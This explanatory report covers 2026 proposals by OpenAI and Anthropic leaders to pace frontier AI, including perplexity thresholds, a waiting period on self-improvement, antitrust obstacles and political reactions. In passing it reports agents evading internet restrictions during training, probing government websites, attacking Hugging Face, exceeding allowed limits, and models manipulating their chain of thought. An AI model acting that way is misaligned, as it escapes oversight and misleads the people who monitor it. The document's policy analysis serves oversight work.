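In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume only with more safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the decision to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI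 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do in tests.

### Pachocki's safety bars

Before that pause, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, the conditions a developer must meet before it continues. He wanted governments to turn company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into widely required rules, with outside auditors, agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

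Pachocki's proposal makes further scaling depend on evidence of safety. It sets no fixed limit on the growth of compute or capabilities, so a developer with good evidence could go as fast as it liked. But he expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is becoming less reliable because newer models can manipulate their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

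His remark that important advances in algorithms tend to go with access to compute also bears on whether a compute limit would work. If he is right, a cap would slow those advances too. But this is the view of one researcher at a company with unusually large computers, and it concerns compute in general more than the size of a single run.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found a contradiction in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki wanted companies to slow down, but he also thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other dangerous AI. The two positions are compatible if only some models are needed for defence, but he did not explain how anyone would decide which ones.

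Three days later OpenAI's head of global affairs adopted much of this as policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. He also wanted international agreement on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI's 2023 proposal also concerned the growth of capabilities, but it included a yearly rate. Lehane wrote that companies should meet the safety bars even if they had to slow down to do so.

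### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) made the most direct call for slower capability growth. Amodei wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress to still seem fast. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

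His plan has three steps, which he thought need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, access similar to an employee's, so that it can check safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
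3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Only the second step would limit a rate, the rate of capability progress. Compute could keep growing under all three steps. Amodei did not define "unchecked", suggest a numerical limit or say how to measure progress. He probably meant progress that outside evaluators had not confirmed as safe, since he described pacing as making sure companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models.

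Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He compared studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models show researchers so much about how alignment works and fails that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

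His argument is stronger for alignment research than for the rest of the work, though in 2023 safety researchers told Scott Alexander that they already had plenty to do with existing models. Many of the tools Anthropic asked for in June, such as ways to verify that rivals have stopped, do not require advanced models to study. Governments could have begun building them in 2023, with or without a pause.

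The extra year or two that Amodei estimates is probably more than the United States could gain by slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project thought a domestic slowdown could gain at most a year or so. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on his third step, which has the least support.

### Whether companies can legally agree to slow down

Companies could not simply sign a deal among themselves, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare at the end of June, analysed the problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's good and bad effects, an approach called the rule of reason, but they condemn some kinds automatically, or "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to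 limit output are a standard example. A joint pause would be an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

Courts might reject a safety defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thought a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any deal. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of lawsuits and triple damages. States can also sue, whatever the federal government decides.

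Felstead applied this to the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause by several developers. Its legal risk depends on how firm the commitment is:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.
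- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk of automatic condemnation is high.

The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm promises, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement between the companies. Unless the government steps in, companies can therefore lawfully coordinate only a weak slowdown.

A yearly growth limit agreed between companies would probably face the same objection. The limit would be milder than a pause because each company could still release a better model every year, but competitors would have agreed on how much their models could improve. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers had no safety justification, so AI companies would have a better case, but the suit shows that antitrust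 law can apply to agreements about research as well as sales.

Felstead saw two ways to make a joint slowdown lawful. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue new guidance on when they would judge such an arrangement by its effects. The guidance would help with federal enforcement but would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. A cleaner solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead thought a law was less likely than guidance in the near term. Amodei accepted that his second step needs government support for legal reasons, which helps explain why the companies took their request to Washington.

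### Suspicions of self-interest

Critics doubted the companies' motives from the start. Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before its June statement, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). OpenAI filed for its own listing around the time it called for an international body, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors.

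The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputed the danger itself. The project, a group of internet policy researchers, had published work arguing that self-improving software would not lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. This objection is more important than the one about motives, because if the group is right, there is much less reason to slow down, whoever is asking.

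Dave Karpf, who studies the writing of technology executives, made the most developed criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf argued that all three steps would benefit Anthropic, which he saw as already winning the race, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

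Karpf was especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies did, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned much less than the company staff they worked beside, they would soon apply for jobs at the companies. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

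The criticism of the evaluators is strong as long as the scheme is voluntary. But Amodei asked governments to make the other companies match it, and a legal duty would answer part of Karpf's objection, though not the part about pay. The broader charge is harder to settle because a proposal can be both sincere and profitable.

### The reply from rivals and from Washington

Altman agreed with Amodei that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. He suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg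 Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, which asked only for the means to slow down.

President Trump rejected the idea more firmly. He wrote in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also had economic reasons to resist, since roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Many officials feared that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

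On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It does not limit compute or capability, or create the tools that the July signatories had asked for. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

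The accord's outside auditors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, so the administration adopted something close to his first step, in voluntary form. It also made a small start on the third. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a series of talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The administration did nothing about the second step, the only one that would limit how fast AI advances.

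## Limits on capability and on self-improvement, November 2026

In the last nine days of November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic made three proposals to limit how capable AI may become or how fast it may improve itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to stop at shared capability limits until they could monitor their models better. Dario Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor. Altman and Brockman, who had signed OpenAI's 2023 proposal to limit yearly growth, now wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. None of the proposals included a yearly rate for growth in compute or capability.

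By November 2026, AI was doing more of the work of improving AI. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic might be improving its models about twice as fast as before on certain well-defined tasks, probably mostly because of help from AI (凤凰网, *AI巨头同日表态*, 2026). *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports that METR stressed that its estimate was very uncertain, and that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Anthropic also said it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

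### Pachocki's common limits

In September, Pachocki argued that no company could safely continue at full speed for much longer. In a post on 22 November, he proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He wanted to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, and that this could happen faster than researchers could improve their monitoring. Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

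In 2023 OpenAI had suggested limiting growth to "a certain rate per year". A yearly rate lets a developer go further once enough time has passed, even if monitoring has not improved, whereas Pachocki's limits do not loosen with time alone. They would hardly slow anyone if researchers reached the milestone within a month, but development would stop at the limit if researchers never reached it.

Company safety policies already work roughly like this, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while its rivals continued. Common limits would remove that problem if every serious competitor followed them.

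The limits would also have to be close together, because companies could keep buying chips and improving algorithms while held at one. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a developer held at one limit for a year could then train a model with 15 times the effective compute of its last one, unless a second limit were set just above the first.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

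perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.8. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

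A large advantage of perplexity over most capability tests is that developers can forecast it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including how well the model would predict text, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Developers also measure perplexity throughout a training run, so they could stop when the model reached a limit.

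Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). One likely reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. If another company's model gave the text in the example the same overall probability, 1/256, but divided it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text no better. Companies can correct for this by measuring per character instead of per token, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

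Small errors in measuring perplexity would matter. If ten times as much effective compute lowers a model's average prediction error by a tenth, roughly as early studies of scaling found, a perplexity of 4 would fall only to about 3.5. At 15x a year, effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months, so a 13% disagreement over how to measure perplexity could hide ten months of progress.

Perplexity also doesn't measure much of the improvement in reasoning models, because post-training can make a model much better at mathematics and programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models through post-training. It could also train on data that made its model good at AI research but mediocre at predicting the test text. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover both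 cases, which would bring back the problems of forecasting and choosing tests that perplexity avoids.

### Altman and Brockman's limit relative to people

OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposed two principles for common industry standards:

- **Limits relative to people.** There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows and as people become more capable.
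- **Proof before progress.** Developers should pass each of a series of capability thresholds only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards.

Altman and Brockman thought that perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", was the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations. They wanted the lowest threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures over time to help establish a shared measure, despite their value to competitors.

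The argument for the limit relative to people applies even if alignment succeeds. Altman and Brockman wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Even if such an AI would hand back control when asked, people who could not follow its reasoning would have no independent way to check that it was aligned. They might also stop making real decisions long before anything went wrong.

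The proposal needs a way to measure the gap between a model's capabilities and a person's. Perplexity is not a suitable measure, because language models already predict text better than people do, and nobody would call most of those models superintelligent. Altman and Brockman also didn't define growth in human capabilities. If it includes what a person can do with an AI assistant, the limit would rise whenever the assistants improved, and it might restrict very little.

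Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had signed *Governance of superintelligence* with Ilya Sutskever in 2023. It differs from the later text in most of the details an agreement would need.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The yearly growth of capability at the frontier | How capable a model may be, in steps, and how far it may exceed people |
| Unit | "AI capability", with no measure | Perplexity and other evaluations |
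| Number | None ("a certain rate per year") | None |
| Condition for going further | Time passing | Sufficient safeguards, with monitoring as the first test |
| Enforcer | A new organisation, eventually with powers to inspect and audit | None |
| Role of government | Could run a joint project, or require companies to follow the agency's rules | None stated, though countries have "a growing stake" in AI |

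The 2026 text is more specific about measurement and what a developer must prove, but it drops the agency. OpenAI still supported government regulation, having called for mandatory national rules in September, but Altman and Brockman described no penalty for a company that exceeded a limit. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and cited OpenAI's September pause as an example of caution that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Unless someone enforces the standards, a company that follows them still risks falling behind.

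If the government had no role, the companies might also break competition law, as they might with a joint pause. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned his September call for slower progress into an outline for a federal law. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believed AI could be built safely. But he wanted developers to slow down enough to get through what he called the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

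Three of the five principles of his proposed law concern inspection. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic had already promised.

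The other two principles would affect speed. One is a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

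Amodei proposed a waiting period to separate the two. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. The wait would give people time to study the model before it was used in that research. Amodei compared it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

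The wait would limit how many generations of models could build on one another in a year. With a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model helps to build the next could have at most about four links a year, and with a 60-day wait about six. It would have little effect while AI development is slow and much more if development sped up:

- If a company needs six months to build a new model after the previous one joins the research, a 90-day wait lengthens each cycle by half, to nine months.
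- If AI researchers cut those six months to one, the same wait makes each cycle four times as long.

These are upper limits, because the older model keeps working during the wait. The rule also does not limit how much better each generation can be, so a company could make fewer, larger improvements. The rule's effect depends on what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. Developers now update their models every few weeks, and a company could try to keep each update below that threshold.

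Amodei's wait would keep research models only 2 to 3 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with about 10 points under the nine-month delay that the AI Futures Project suggested in August. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the project's modelling suggests Amodei's wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thought the idea was promising but wanted a longer wait.

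### Capability thresholds instead of compute caps

Amodei's remaining principle is pacing the frontier itself. According to UA.News, a law could do this by limiting the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable, or by forbidding them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers the thresholds. According to Diario TI, he wanted a qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models, to set them, and he gave no values himself. He also welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, which such an agency could use.

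Capability thresholds would cover gains from better algorithms and let a company with good safeguards continue. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated the compute that developers needed for 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. His analysis suggests that compute caps alone would probably not slow such work dramatically. But the compute needed for improvements that took significant resources doubled each year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

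Lifland disagreed with Amodei and preferred caps on the compute used for AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project had ranked limits on estimated risk highest, but it has since argued that pacing based on safety cases, which require a developer to show that its system is safe enough, is the wrong method for now. Amodei wanted a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland thought disputed judgements were unavoidable while the science of risk assessment was so immature. He still wanted the government to be able to block models, since the alternative was to trust the companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

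The disagreement is mostly about which mistakes are worse. A cap on research compute would slow careful and careless companies alike, along with work that posed little danger. A capability threshold would slow only the models that reached it, but a dangerous model could go ahead if the agency misjudged its safeguards. Like a company safety policy, the threshold would also do nothing before a model reached it. A compute cap is still the easier place to start, though a threshold would become more attractive if researchers learned to measure safety better.

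Amodei would apply the whole law only to companies at or near the frontier. According to UA.News, he left that boundary to the regulator and did not define it by compute or capability. Some start-ups and developers of open models would therefore not know whether the law covered them until the regulator decided.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic adopted a short version of the waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety, security and alignment work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic might lengthen the period over time. Amodei called it an experiment. A 14-day wait could still allow a sequence of 26 models a year, each helping to develop the next.

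Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

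Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 5x growth a year, the largest training run grows by about 20% in six weeks. But Anthropic did not limit the size of the January run, so the delay postpones growth in compute without necessarily reducing it.

The 14-day rule may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay to pre-training. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The rule applies again to each new model, while the delay happens once and other research continues during it.

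Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14 days were hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but now thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. At 14 days each, the waits would add at most 84 days.

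Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected instead that outsiders can't confirm the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the documents for its stock market listing, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. False statements in such documents carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

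Evaluators inside the company could check both measures if they had enough access. But Mowshowitz thought the laboratories were not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubted that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade the rules. Anthropic writes one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy.

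### Responses from industry and Washington

Google described how AI was speeding up its work just before Amodei asked for limits. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. Ten days earlier, he said on a company podcast that AI agents could propose and test hypotheses, train experimental models and check the results. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. It is hard to keep up a voluntary wait while a rival moves that fast, which supports Amodei's case for making the wait law.

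UA.News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown could reduce its orders. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argued that the laboratories, by contrast, could save money by slowing down, because each new model costs more than the last.

Other critics worried about the regulators themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also thought that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let the leaders shut out newcomers. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubted that this was a typical case of regulatory capture, according to UA.News. He argued that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and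 that business loses influence when the public starts to care about an issue. AI regulation is now debated very publicly, but companies can still shape the details that few voters follow.

Anthropic's own lobbying gave critics a better argument. In his essay, Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further, and did not want companies that complied to be protected from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. But according to Diario TI, a bill drafted by Anthropic and leaked in October would have overridden state laws. One of the company's top lobbyists later promised to revise it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, despite what Amodei wrote in his essays.

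Lifland objected to the essay's limited attention to China. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thought reducing them that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he proposed that American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

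In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have a bill to ban superintelligence. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and passing the bill would settle that in advance. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence and a way to tell when a model in training is getting close to it, but not a yearly rate or series of thresholds.

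Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections improved the prospects for some kind of AI law, and some lawmakers were discussing a dedicated Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times. President Trump still opposed broad restrictions. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, which makes mandatory testing or reporting more likely than a ban or a legally required wait.

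The administration did tighten one control on compute. New American rules on remote access to AI chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. Like earlier export controls, the new rules do not limit how fast American companies scale up. As of 3 December, no government outside the United States seems to have taken up any of the three November proposals.
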